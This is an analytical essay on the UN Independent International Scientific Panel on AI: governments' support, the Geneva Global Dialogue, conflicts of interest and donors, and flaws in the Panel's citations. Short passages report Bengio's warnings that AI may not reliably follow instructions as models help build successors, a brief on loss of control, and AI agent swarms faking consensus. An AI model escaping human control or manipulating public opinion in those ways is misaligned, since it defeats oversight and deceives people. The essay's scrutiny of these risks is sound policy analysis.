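Supporters of the Panel gave two main replies. Guterres argued that the Panel would let all states take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. This is a fairly good answer to the charge of overreach, since giving every state the same information doesn't take decisions away from any of them. Spain's delegate, who also spoke for Costa Rica, said that AI creates an interdependence that calls for "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". That may be true, but it would do little to reassure a government that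 suspects the Panel is a first step towards such frameworks.

Annalena Baerbock, the President of the General Assembly, made a better argument about the UN's mandate in July, though she did not mention the United States. In a press appearance recorded in the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, she said the drafters of the UN Charter had recognised that countries must solve global economic, social and humanitarian problems together. Lovelace's list of core missions left out economic and social cooperation, and a scientific report on AI looks like fairly ordinary UN work when that is included.

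Few of the United States' allies accepted its argument. AP reports that allies in Europe, Asia and elsewhere voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Canada, Australia, Israel and South Korea were among 15 countries that joined the European Union's statement welcoming the Panel.

### What supporters wanted

The table compares what five supporters asked for in their speeches around the February vote with what they asked for in June, when the co-chairs briefed the Assembly.

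| | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China | Impartial advice on fair access to AI, and findings that inform the Global Dialogue | Concrete recommendations, including on financing and technology transfer |
| European Union | Scientific excellence and independence | Briefs on nine subjects, and safeguards against conflicts of interest |
| United Kingdom | Public procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements | A clear methodology and work plan, and better access to expertise and ways of testing AI |
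| China | Capacity-building as a "core issue" | Practical recommendations, and more sharing of open-source AI |
| Iran | A voice for developing countries | Technology transfer, accountable companies and respect for national sovereignty |

The European Union and the United Kingdom mostly talked about how the Panel should work. The other three talked more about what their countries or bloc should get from it. This difference continues the disagreement from the 2025 negotiations.

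The Group of 77 also described a somewhat broader role for the Panel than the Assembly had given it. In the founding resolution, the Assembly asked for assessments of AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts". In its February statement, the Group of 77 added "governance" to those subjects and "evidence-based advice" to the work the Panel would produce. An assessment might cover how well a screening tool works in rural clinics, whereas advice would cover whether a health ministry should buy it. The request is understandable, because many poorer governments have few specialists who could turn an assessment into advice.

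The British request was much easier to meet. The UK's delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and then publish the procedures. The members agreed on many of these points in Madrid but do not appear to have published them.

### The June briefing

Thirty states spoke individually at the briefing on 19 June, along with four groups of states and the Holy See, an observer. None of them opposed the Panel. The automatic transcript from UN Transcripts shows no speaker from the United States.

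African delegates gave some of the clearest reasons for supporting the Panel. Uganda's delegate said that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems. Morocco's delegate pointed out that governments had so far learned about AI from the companies that build it. A country that can't evaluate these systems has to rely on the companies' own claims about how good they are, so even a cautious independent report would be an improvement.

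Delegates were less united on whether the Panel should give recommendations. Bengio told them that it does not, because weighing values and choices is a job for countries at the Global Dialogue. China, Kenya and the Philippines spoke after this answer and still looked forward to the Panel's recommendations, though they may have been reading prepared speeches. India, which belongs to the same bloc, took the opposite view. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, its ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), asked that the work stay "firmly anchored" in the agreed mandate and warned the Panel against "policy prescription". Switzerland also said that political recommendations were not the Panel's role.

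Even co-chair Ressa was inconsistent about whether the Panel would recommend policies. She told delegates that recommending policies was "your job", then said a few sentences later that "we recommend, but you must create and implement policies". This was probably a slip in a live answer, but a delegate who wanted recommendations could have left thinking that some were coming.

States also differed on how much the Panel should emphasize risk. India wanted it to give equal attention to how developing countries can benefit from AI, and Morocco wanted to hear about AI's benefits for development as well as its risks. France's delegate encouraged the members not to be afraid of sounding the alarm, while South Korea's delegate wanted AI governance to be "evidence-driven rather than fear-driven".

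Russia's delegate wanted the report to be politically neutral and to stay out of military matters. The delegate also asked how people could keep control of AI as models begin to help build their successors. Bengio replied that the leading companies plan to build AI systems that design the next ones, and that science cannot yet ensure that AI will follow instructions. He gave much the same answer to Indonesia, which had asked what the most important unanswered scientific question was.

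He also gave a more immediate warning that people without expert knowledge can now use the most advanced systems to launch cyberattacks, possibly against software that the whole world depends on. He confirmed that the report left out military uses, but said criminals and terrorists could use the same abilities.

Several delegations worried about the influence of technology companies. The European Union wanted to make sure members' employers could not see the Panel's internal discussions. Ressa said the safeguards were continuing disclosure of conflicts of interest, confidentiality arrangements, and strict limits on who can attend meetings or read documents.

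The co-chairs had much less to say about money. The Group of 77 asked how to make innovative financing work and how to deal with intellectual property barriers. Algeria asked where countries with limited resources should focus their efforts, and Bangladesh asked how countries that use AI without building it could avoid depending on big technology companies. None of them got a direct answer in the meeting, though the Assembly's President had said that the co-chairs could reply in writing. The Panel could help answer Algeria's question by comparing the results of past programmes, but it can do less with the Group of 77's question about financing, because research can't settle who pays.

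### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The co-chairs presented the Preliminary Report on the morning of 6 July. The programme from UN Transcripts gave them a prominent place, straight after the opening ceremony and before the ministers' speeches. But the report was only five days old, so the ministers had presumably written most of their speeches already.

Sources disagree about how many countries attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that all 193 member states took part. The EU (2026) counted more than 170 countries. The lowest figure, 163, comes from the summary by the meeting's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. This figure is probably the most reliable. Estonia's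 ambassador also told journalists on the first day that some countries were still missing.

Over 60 ministers came, so at most about two in five delegations included one. Germany sent Karsten Wildberger, its federal minister for digital transformation, according to the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Roberto Viola, a director-general at the European Commission, spoke for the European Union.

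The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, to the meeting. Tanner and colleagues describe this as participation "at the working level" and report that Strickland stressed adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Sending anyone was a small concession, because the American delegate had called the Dialogue itself an overreach five months earlier. Sending Strickland let the United States state its views without giving the UN process much status.

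The European Union gave the Panel its warmest endorsement. In the EU's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Viola said that the Panel's preliminary findings had "already made an important contribution" and that the political debate on AI was outpacing the empirical one. He said governments were making decisions based on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. He did not name a finding that had changed European policy or link any of the EU laws or investments he mentioned to the Panel's work.

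Guterres used the meeting to set out his own agenda. IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations, lists his four priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. According to Tanner and colleagues, he also proposed a pledge on child safety and called for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. The Panel's mandate does not allow it to propose any of these. He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject the Panel cannot study.

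### Did the outcome use the report?

The Dialogue was not set up to produce a negotiated agreement. When an AFP journalist asked whether there would be a joint statement, El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, pointed to the co-chairs' summary. She said that the summary and the Panel's report would be the foundation for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and for any common understandings that states reach there. The report therefore has a formal place in the process, but states can discuss it without accepting it.

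CADE's short account of the summary does not mention the Panel, but it includes an idea central to the Preliminary Report, that countries need to move beyond access to AI and build the capacity to develop, shape and govern it. This is weak evidence of the Panel's influence, because developing countries had been making the same point for months. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers received before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

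Governments may have influenced the Panel's choice of topics. In November the Panel issued its brief on AI capacity. The members had not listed this subject in July, but China had asked them in February to treat it as a core issue. They could have chosen it for their own reasons, but they almost certainly knew that many governments wanted it.

Experts who discussed the Dialogue at a closed forum on 23 July gave it mixed reviews, according to Tanner and colleagues. Several thought the Panel's report had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Others found the discussion in Geneva abstract. Participants also noted that the Panel's members serve for three years, but the Assembly has so far provided for only one more Dialogue. Unless states extend the Dialogue, the Panel could lose its main audience in 2027, with more than a year and a half of its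 members' terms left.

### Support in words and in decisions

Governments have shown their support in several ways, and some cost them more than others:

| Kind of support | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | The European Union's speech in Geneva | A government wants the Panel to succeed |
| Citation | Baerbock quoted the report's point that closing gaps takes sustained investment | The report is useful in an argument |
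| Formal role | The report will inform the 2027 Dialogue | States will have it in front of them |
| Money | Germany, Japan and Spain appear among the donors | Governments value the Panel enough to pay for it |
| A decision that relies on a finding | No example in the official statements from June and July | The Panel has changed what a government does |

The donors' names come from Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a favourable review by a Chinese academic centre that should not be read as official Chinese policy. It welcomes the report's attention to poorer countries and the Panel's recognition of Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek as important to open AI development.

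The empty last row is not a serious failing, because the report was only days old when most of these speeches were given, and laws and budgets take months or years. A convincing example of the Panel's influence would be a health ministry that changed how it tests chatbots and cited the Panel's evidence on local languages as the reason. It would be less convincing if the ministry had already planned the change and added the citation afterwards.

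Governments have made firmer commitments elsewhere. In June the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on a pro-growth approach to AI at a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and wants to base in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that some experts saw the Chinese project as largely for show.

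Many governments see no need to choose between supporting the Panel and working with the United States. Costa Rica, which helped negotiate the founding resolution, and El Salvador, which co-chaired the Dialogue, both joined the US-led Pax Silica at the June summit.

The September brief gave the US government a more direct reason to take an interest, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are American companies. But the government can investigate them itself, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into OpenAI. The US could therefore be concerned about the incident without accepting the Panel. Better signs of acceptance would be a US official citing the brief, the US delegation asking a question at the next Assembly briefing, or the US contributing to the Panel's costs.

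States may have to take a clearer position in 2027, when the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact and can consider the Panel's future. If the United States asks for another recorded vote, the 72 states that took no position in February 2026 will be able to judge the Panel by at least one full report.

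## How independent is the Panel?

When the Preliminary Report came out, Guterres called the Panel "fully independent", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Bengio had told the Assembly in June that the Panel was independent of every company, government and institution, "even the UN itself", according to UN Transcripts.

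Critics have shown that several Panel members, and some of the people who support and fund the Panel, have ties to organisations with a stake in its findings, and that the public can't check how the Panel handles those ties. Nobody appears to have shown that a government, a company or the UN changed one of the findings.

### What members promise as "experts on mission"

The Panel's members have the legal status of experts on mission, like members of the UN's International Law Commission. The *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002), which the General Assembly adopted long before the Panel existed, set out their rights and duties.

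Experts on mission have the legal immunities they need to do their work. These cover official acts and continue after the expert's service ends, so a government should find it hard to take a member to court over something written in a Panel report. But immunity would not stop a government from cutting that member's research grant.

Each expert signs a declaration not to seek or accept instructions from "any Government or other source external to the Organization". This covers instructions from governments and companies, but not from the UN itself. The Preliminary Report omits "external to the Organization" when it describes the promise, which makes the promise sound broader than it is.

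The regulations contain several other duties that matter for the Panel:

- Members may not pass unpublished information to a government, an employer or anyone else without authorisation, unless their UN duties require it.
- They may not accept pay, gifts or honours from outside the UN for their official work.
- They must avoid public statements that reflect badly on their impartiality.

The first duty is a firmer answer than Ressa gave in June, when the European Union asked how the Panel would keep members' employers out of its discussions. But it is hard to enforce. According to the official commentary on the regulations, the UN may be able to do little about a former expert who breaks confidentiality, beyond noting the breach on file and not hiring that person again.

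The commentary also says that the Secretary-General, or the body that appointed an expert, could end that expert's assignment. The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members, so governments could in theory vote to remove one. The commentary isn't legally binding, and there is no sign that any government has tried to remove a member.

### Independence from governments

The main safeguard is that the text does not need any government's approval. A state with influence over one member would still influence only one of 40, and Bengio told the Assembly that no member can veto what the majority thinks.

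Some governments nonetheless talk about members as if they were national representatives. At the June briefing, Poland's delegate was "happy and proud" that a Polish citizen sat on the Panel. That is fairly harmless, but Brazil's delegate linked a member to national policy, saying that Teresa Ludermir "embodies the broader approach that Brazil has consistently advocated for". This could make it slightly awkward for Ludermir, a professor at a Brazilian federal university, to support a finding that Brazil dislikes. The remark shows what Brazil hopes for, but it is not evidence of anything Ludermir has done.

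Several members also have ties to governments. The clearest cases on the United Nations list are Yutaka Matsuo and Andrei Neznamov, who chair national bodies on AI in Japan and Russia. Qinghua Lu is a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Jian Wang directs Zhejiang Lab in China. Working at a public laboratory is a fairly weak tie, because researchers almost everywhere depend on state money. Advising a government on its AI strategy is a stronger one, because the Panel may have to assess whether such strategies work.

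Neznamov is the only member whose appointment a government challenged by name or nationality in the debate. Ukraine, which Russia invaded in 2022, expressed "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee on the day of the vote, according to UNRIC. Its delegate said the nominee had close links with Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank", and that this could be a conflict of interest.

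The delegate was right about Neznamov's links but seems to have exaggerated his job. The official list describes him as "Managing Director of Human-Centric AI at Sberbank", a post inside the bank. Ukraine objected to one member rather than to the whole Panel, since it also joined the European Union's statement welcoming the appointments. The UN's account of the meeting includes no Russian reply.

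The more serious worry is that a member who lives under an authoritarian government may find it risky to sign something that government dislikes. The Preliminary Report offers some evidence against this. It warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". All 40 members had the chance to reject the final text and none did, including those from Russia, China and Iran. However, the warning was easier to accept because it didn't name a country.

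The founding resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality, and the official list names two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. But Ressa is a citizen of both the Philippines and the United States, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. If second nationalities count, the Panel has three Americans. The UN presumably counted only the nationality listed beside each name. The United States voted against the whole list, so this seems unlikely to reflect American influence.

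### Independence from companies

In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke counts four Panel members at big American technology firms but does not name them. They are almost certainly the first four people in this table, which comes from the official list.

| Member | Company | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft | Leads its AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Joëlle Barral | Google DeepMind | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation |
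| Maximilian Nickel | Meta | Research director |
| Silvio Savarese | Salesforce | Chief scientist |
| Andrei Neznamov | Sberbank | Managing director of human-centric AI |
| Román Orús | Multiverse Computing | Co-founder and CSO |
| Awa Bousso Dramé | CoastGIS | Chief executive |

The three academics who co-founded companies (Tuka Alhanai, Vukosi Marivate and Piotr Sankowski) bring the total to ten people, or a quarter of the Panel. The list does not show whether Marivate and Sankowski still have a stake in their companies.

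Even the count of ten members with industry ties may be too low. Oweke points out that industry funds much AI research, which pulls the research towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society. A professor whose laboratory runs on a company's grants could depend on that company as much as an employee does, but would not appear in the table. Oweke adds that some big firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

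Four of the Panel's 40 members can't dictate a report that needs broad support. They could have more influence in the seven working groups, which averaged fewer than six members each. It's easy to find passages in which a member's employer had an interest. The executive summary's first example of AI's benefits to science is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. The reference list also includes a company blog post about GigaChat, Sberbank's language model.

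Both choices are easy to defend. AlphaFold is one of AI's best-documented successes, and GigaChat appears among references to models from China, France, India and elsewhere. But readers can't tell whether Barral or Neznamov worked on those passages.

The report also contains much that the companies would dislike, including criticism of the concentration of AI in a few firms and of the practice of letting developers test their own models. The four members employed by big American firms accepted that text along with everyone else. This doesn't rule out the softening of some passages, but such criticism would be surprising in a report that the industry had captured.

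### Disclosure and recusal

In its FAQ, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists only two safeguards for its independence. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and they serve in their personal capacity. The disclosures are not in the FAQ, the official list or the Preliminary Report, and the Panel does not appear to have published them elsewhere.

Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden made the missing declarations of interest their main criticism in Tech Policy Press a week after the report came out. They wrote that the omission was "not evidence of capture", but that the public was being asked to trust the members simply because they were scientists. They wanted the Panel to publish each member's interests and set up a standing committee with recusal rules to keep members out of work where they have a conflict. The World Health Organization discloses its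 experts' interests before meetings and reports.

United Nations regulations already include a general recusal rule. Experts on mission may not help manage a business, or hold a financial interest in one, if they or the business could benefit from their UN position. Anyone in that situation must give up the financial interest or formally withdraw from the matter.

The rule is hard to apply to a report about a whole industry. Almost any finding about AI could help or hurt Google, so a strict reading would require a Google employee with shares in the company to withdraw from nearly everything. A loose reading would never require anyone to withdraw. Members could also have a conflict when a finding hurts their employer's competitor. The September brief was about a failure at OpenAI, which competes with both Google and Meta, and the Panel has not said whether Barral or Nickel took part.

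The Panel could solve most of this with a more specific rule, such as barring members from drafting or editing passages about their employers' products. It may have agreed on something similar in private. Ressa told the Assembly that when members worry about undue influence, they raise it and are "very transparent about it among the panel". Those discussions are useful to the members, but outsiders can't see them.

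Neither the founding resolution nor the regulations require public disclosure. Under the regulations, experts have to file a financial statement only if the Secretary-General asks for one, and the statement stays confidential.

Some campaigners think disclosure is the wrong remedy for conflicts of interest. The European Union's AI Act created a different scientific panel, whose members must be independent of every company that provides AI systems. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), the Irish civil liberties group ICCL urged the European Commission to apply that requirement strictly. It quoted a former American safety regulator's view that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed", and suggested that experts with conflicts could join an advisory forum instead.

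That test would exclude at least the four members from big American firms. But the European panel helps enforce a law and may see companies' documents, so a biased member could do more direct damage there. The UN Panel only writes assessments, and it has good reason to want people who know how companies build AI, because developers know much more about their models than anyone else. It could get some of that knowledge by consulting company scientists without making them members. Having four such members on a panel of 40 seems acceptable if the public can see their interests and knows when they stepped aside, but neither is public at the moment.

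### Independence from the UN

The UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings, and the staff who help with drafting are accountable to the Panel for the content. These are good safeguards, but the UN is still closer to the Panel than any government or company is.

Members sign a declaration that requires them to act "with the interests of the United Nations only in view". This is an odd promise for scientists who may have to assess the UN's own work, though it makes sense for someone who investigates a crisis on the UN's behalf. In June, Ressa listed the effectiveness of AI governance instruments as a possible subject for a brief. One such instrument is UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and three of the nine rapporteurs for the Preliminary Report came from UNESCO. If the Panel writes that brief, it should probably choose rapporteurs from outside UNESCO.

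ODET coordinates the Secretariat although, according to Oweke, governments had not wanted it to. The founding resolution doesn't say who should coordinate the work, so Guterres was free to choose ODET.

ODET also helped review the candidates, and it raises the Panel's money and handles its publicity. The Umeå researchers note that ODET has its own policy mandate and want a "clear firewall" between it and the scientific work.

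The Panel's drafting is already partly separate from ODET, because none of the drafting staff or rapporteurs for the Preliminary Report came from that office. So ODET had much more opportunity to affect how the UN presented the report than what the Panel wrote in it.

The evidence fits that pattern. The UN's publicity stated some of the report's warnings more strongly than the report did, though partly because it quoted the co-chairs. The passage in the report that suits the UN best calls a UN-based platform for talks on AI "one promising option". A UN official might have suggested it, but it is at least as likely that people who volunteer for a UN panel already think the UN should have a role.

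The Secretary-General has some influence over members too. Guterres proposed all 40, and under the regulations the Secretary-General has the main say in whether an expert has a conflict of interest. Guterres also used the Preliminary Report to urge governments to act. It would be better if someone without a political agenda judged conflicts, and January 2027, when a new Secretary-General takes office, would be a convenient time to change this.

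### Who pays

The Assembly gave the Panel no new budget, so the Panel depends on voluntary contributions. In the Preliminary Report, the Secretariat thanks four donors and says the Panel could not have done its job without them. They are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose money the Umeå researchers trace to the technology sector.

Voluntary funding gives donors influence even if they never ask for anything, because they can stop paying at any time without explanation. If the four donors gave equal amounts, losing one would cost the Panel a quarter of its donations, so members might hesitate to publish something a donor would hate. Donors can also earmark money for a particular purpose, such as a meeting or a brief on a subject they care about. The Panel could then end up studying whatever attracts funding.

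Nobody has shown that either has happened, but the dependence itself is clear from Bengio's request in June for more money for in-person meetings. On the day the Assembly appointed the members, Spain had offered to host the first one.

The Preliminary Report names the donors but gives no amounts or conditions, and does not separate money from help in kind, such as a free venue. This provides little of the "full transparency" that the founding resolution asks for. A panel that got 90% of its donations from Germany would be in a very different position from one with four equal donors, and readers can't tell which is closer to the truth.

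Citizens of the three donor countries hold four of the 40 seats, with two for Germany and one each for Japan and Spain. This is weak evidence that donations influenced who was chosen, because rich countries are more likely to have well-known AI researchers and also more likely to give money.

The resolution doesn't exclude donations from AI companies, though none of the four donors is one. A donation from an AI company would hurt the Panel's reputation far more than the money would help, so the Panel would be wise to rule out such donations in advance.

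The Umeå researchers suggest pooling contributions so that no donor's money pays for a particular piece of work. This would prevent earmarking but would not stop a large donor from leaving. More donors would help with that, especially governments outside the rich world. Even small contributions from those governments would make the Panel look less like a project of a few wealthy countries. In a one-sentence note below the researchers' article, the editors of Tech Policy Press disclose that they have received Omidyar money too, so readers can judge for themselves.

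### The co-chairs' other roles

Bengio is scientific director and co-president of the AI safety non-profit LawZero, according to Media Rights Agenda, and chairs the International AI Safety Report. Both roles are public and overlap with the Panel's work.

LawZero could attract money and attention more easily if governments took the loss of control over AI more seriously, which was the subject of the Panel's first brief. Before that brief came out, the Umeå researchers thought the Preliminary Report already put frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of harms from existing systems. They wrote that these priorities "mirror the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members". They named nobody and said they did not doubt anyone's integrity, but they complained that the Panel had not explained how it chose its priorities.

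The overlap is weak evidence that Bengio steered the Panel. Only two of the report's eight main findings are about AI's capabilities and control. The break-in at Hugging Face was also an obvious reason for the first brief, so a panel with a different co-chair might well have chosen the same subject.

The recusal rule might apply to Bengio too. It covers any "business or other concern" that could benefit from an expert's UN position, and "other concern" could include a non-profit such as LawZero. Keeping one of the world's leading experts on AI safety out of every discussion of the subject would be excessive, but the Panel could disclose LawZero's funders and Bengio's role in the September brief.

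Governments may also count the same opinion twice, because the Panel and the International AI Safety Report have the same chair, and the Panel took the idea of the "evidence dilemma" from the Safety Report. A minister who sees the two reports agree about the risks of AI might take the second as independent confirmation of the first. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had reached the same conclusion independently.

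Bengio came to the Panel with experience of running a large international assessment and a good knowledge of the evidence on risk. That must have helped a group of strangers who had 17 weeks to publish a report. It should also help the two projects avoid doing the same work, which the United Kingdom's delegate asked about in June.

Ressa's position raises the same worry in a milder form. She runs Rappler, and news organisations have a stake in how governments respond to AI's effects on information. The Panel's finding that AI can "erode the shared reality" is also close to what she has campaigned on for years. Neither co-chair has hidden these views, so governments can allow for them when reading the Panel's work. The Panel could make this easier in its 2027 report by marking the findings that rest mainly on the Safety Report or on members' own research.

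## How rigorous is the Panel's work?

Governments need to know five things before they rely on a scientific assessment:

- how the authors searched for evidence and chose what to include
- whether outside experts reviewed the draft
- how sure the authors are of each finding
- where experts disagree
- whether the cited sources support the claims

The Preliminary Report gives little or no information on the first three, and its coverage of disagreement varies by chapter. Several of its most important numbers match their sources, but some other claims cite works on unrelated subjects, including a 1950 human rights treaty.

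### Search and selection

In their report, the Panel's members describe their process mostly by saying how many meetings they held. They name no databases or search terms, and give no rule for including studies. Medical researchers who review the evidence on a drug normally publish these details so that another team can repeat the search and see what the first one left out. A report on all of AI could hardly give this much detail for every topic, but each working group could have written a paragraph on how it chose its studies.

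Without that, readers can't tell whether a study is typical of its field or just one that a member happened to know. For example, the Panel writes that AI tools improved the monitoring of conflicts between people and wildlife by 65%. It uses this figure, from a single article, as evidence that productivity gains are clearest for well-defined tasks. Other studies might have found 10% or 100%.

The Panel also says it has "inventoried" the instruments for governing AI, and counts over 40 types, but it doesn't print the inventory. It cites a database from the MIT AI Risk Initiative for the count, so it's unclear how much of this work the Panel did itself.

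The September brief is easier to follow because it depends on a few sources that the Panel names on its web page. Tucker and colleagues ask why the Panel chose the Hugging Face break-in for its first brief, and why it treated the incident as a problem with AI agents instead of an ordinary failure of secure design. The choice is easy to defend because the incident was serious and unusually well documented, but a case that attracts attention because it is alarming is unlikely to be typical.

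### Outside review

The Preliminary Report lists no outside reviewers. The Panel's members describe it as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests that they planned to consult them after publication. The IPCC, by contrast, has thousands of experts comment on its drafts before publication.

The members could read each other's drafts, a kind of review that works less well on subjects where the Panel has few specialists. For instance, an outside economist would probably have noticed that the economy chapter describes one productivity forecast in two different ways.

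Some people outside the Panel may have contributed to its report. Mila, the institute that Bengio founded, says that "several members of the Mila community" helped create it. The report credits only the 40 members and the Secretariat's staff. The Mila contributors may be among those credited, listed under other affiliations, or the Panel may have left them out. A list of acknowledgements would have made this clear.

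### Confidence and disagreement

The IPCC rates its confidence in its main findings from very low to very high, and it uses "likely" only for a probability of at least 66%. This lets readers tell a well-established result from an educated guess.

The Panel has no scale for expressing likelihood, and it uses "may", "could" and "likely" without defining them. For instance, it writes that national security considerations "will likely restrict access to the most powerful models", and cites no source. A government that planned to depend on those models would want to know whether "likely" meant 60% or 95%.

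The Panel lists seven areas where it cannot draw confident conclusions. But it introduces them as examples, so readers can't assume that it is confident about everything else.

The members describe their mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements", and some chapters do this well. The chapter on the economy gives competing forecasts and explains why they differ. The case study on elections mentions that a social media platform disputed the findings against it.

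The chapter on AI science is much weaker in this respect. It presents only one sequence of short-, medium- and long-term developments. For part of this outlook, it cites a study that consulted over 270 AI researchers from 36 countries. That many researchers must have disagreed, but the chapter includes none of their disagreement. The seven working groups probably had no common standard for reporting uncertainty.

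The September brief is better. According to the Panel's press release, the brief separates what the incident shows from "possible future trajectories". It also makes clear that experts disagree about extreme outcomes.

### Do the citations support the claims?

The Panel writes that schools with well-prepared teachers have seen gains from AI tools that were "human-centred and pedagogically driven". Its only source for this is a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave laptops to schoolchildren. That study cannot show that today's AI teaching tools work. Other studies might support the claim, but the Panel doesn't cite them there. In the reference list, stray asterisks surround the journal's name, so someone probably pasted the entry from another program.

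The Panel also gives two versions of a statistic about new jobs. It writes in the executive summary that "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new", but in the chapter on the economy that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The study cited in the chapter has "1940–2018" in its title, so the chapter has the right date. The summary also omits "United States", which turns a finding about one country into a claim about jobs in general.

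This matters more than a typical slip because officials may read only the summary. Other claims in the summary, such as those about self-driving laboratories and deaths linked to chatbots, are also less accurate than the chapters.

References 345 and 346 have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at most one can have the right address. Both are supposedly papers on language technology for African healthcare from the same 2025 workshop. Reference 346 is more likely to be correct because it includes page numbers. Reference 345 could be a real paper with the wrong address or a paper that doesn't exist, and we can't tell which from the reference list alone.

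The following claims also have citations that don't fit, judging by the titles and dates of the works:

| Claim | What the Panel cites | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Standard measures of AI capacity miss two important dimensions | The European Convention on Human Rights, from 1950 | The treaty is decades older than these measures |
| Task-specific AI is easier to govern than general-purpose AI in high-stakes fields | A 2019 review of the politics of digital farming | It covers one field and predates today's chatbots |
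| Groups of AI agents can infiltrate communities and fake a consensus | A 2019 article on deepfakes, and a study of politicians who dismiss true stories as false | Neither title is about AI agents |
| Synthetic media make real content harder to recognise | A paper on how code-writing models memorise their training data | It is about a different subject |
| A quarter of the world's people are offline | A review of AI tutoring, and an international survey of school students | Neither is an obvious source for the whole population |

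The figure for people offline is about right despite the bad citation, since coverage of the November brief put it at 24%. A 2026 paper on "malicious AI swarms", already in the Panel's reference list, would be a better source for the claim about AI agents.

Many of these errors look like numbering mistakes. For example, the Panel also cites the human rights convention in the case study on elections, where it is a sensible source. The members may have mixed up some numbers when they combined the working groups' references.

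The farming review is the most serious case in the table. The Panel relies heavily on the distinction between task-specific and general-purpose AI, and the chapter on AI's uses cites only this review to support it. An earlier passage making a similar point also cites the review, along with guidelines on reporting medical prediction models.

Some claims have no citation. The Panel writes that "studies document harmful responses in 9% of interactions" when people use chatbots for mental health, but doesn't identify the studies. The next reference is a news story about lawsuits. The Panel also gives no clear source for its evidence from 12 countries on early help for hungry households. The intended source may have been a World Food Programme review of such schemes, which is in the reference list but never cited in the text.

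Another of the Panel's citations may match its source but still mislead readers. The Panel cites the UN's trade and development body for the finding that 118 countries are "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". That number matches the Advisory Body's 2024 count of countries that took part in none of seven non-UN initiatives. If the Panel's number comes from that count, its wording is much too broad, because many of those countries had since helped to negotiate the resolution that created the Panel.

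Several of the most important numbers do hold up:

- the practice gains of 48% and 127% in the Turkish tutoring trial
- the 600,000 people whom AI helped to screen for eye disease in India
- the increases in persuasiveness of up to 51% from training and 27% from instructions
- Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years

The Panel's figure of a roughly 15% employment gap among young Americans is also a fair summary of the research at the time. So the Panel seems to have been more careful with its main numbers than with its general statements.

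None of the errors overturns any of the eight main findings. But they come from a search for problems, not a random sample, so they can't show what share of the report's citations is wrong. A fair estimate would require picking perhaps 50 citations at random and reading every source.

### What kinds of sources the Panel used

The reference list has 386 entries. About 40 repeat a work listed elsewhere, which leaves roughly 345 different works.

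| Type of source | Entries | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with an address or number on arXiv, a website for preprints | 46 | 12% |
| Works that name an AI developer as author or publisher | 20 | 5% |
| Works that name a Panel member as an author | 17 | 4% |
| The International AI Safety Report and its updates | 3 | 1% |

The categories overlap, and the first three counts are minimums. Preprints are papers that researchers post before a journal has reviewed them. The list also includes economics working papers and a medical preprint from another website. Some papers by company researchers don't name the company, and "et al." could include other Panel members.

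A 12% share of preprints seems reasonable, even low, for a report on AI. Journals can take a year to review a paper, and by then the models in it may be out of date. But the Panel could have told readers when an important claim depended on a preprint.

Eleven of the 20 company sources document open models, such as Qwen and Mistral. These are less worrying, because a developer is a natural source for the fact that its model exists. Relying on companies is a bigger problem in cybersecurity, where Anthropic supplied much of the evidence about what its own model could do.

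The members cite their own work fairly sparingly, but the Panel sometimes relies on it heavily. The Panel devotes a full page to why language models can write fluent text that is false. It adapted the page's diagram from a 2025 article that Panel member Bernhard Schölkopf wrote with a co-author. The explanation may well be good, but readers would have benefited from knowing how widely other researchers accept it.

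The International AI Safety Report also had more influence than its three entries suggest. The Panel cites them eight times, including twice in the main takeaways of its domain chapters, on alignment risks and the evidence dilemma. Using an existing assessment saved time, but where the Panel cites a summary instead of the original studies, readers have to go to a second report for the evidence.

### Does the definition of AI leave people out?

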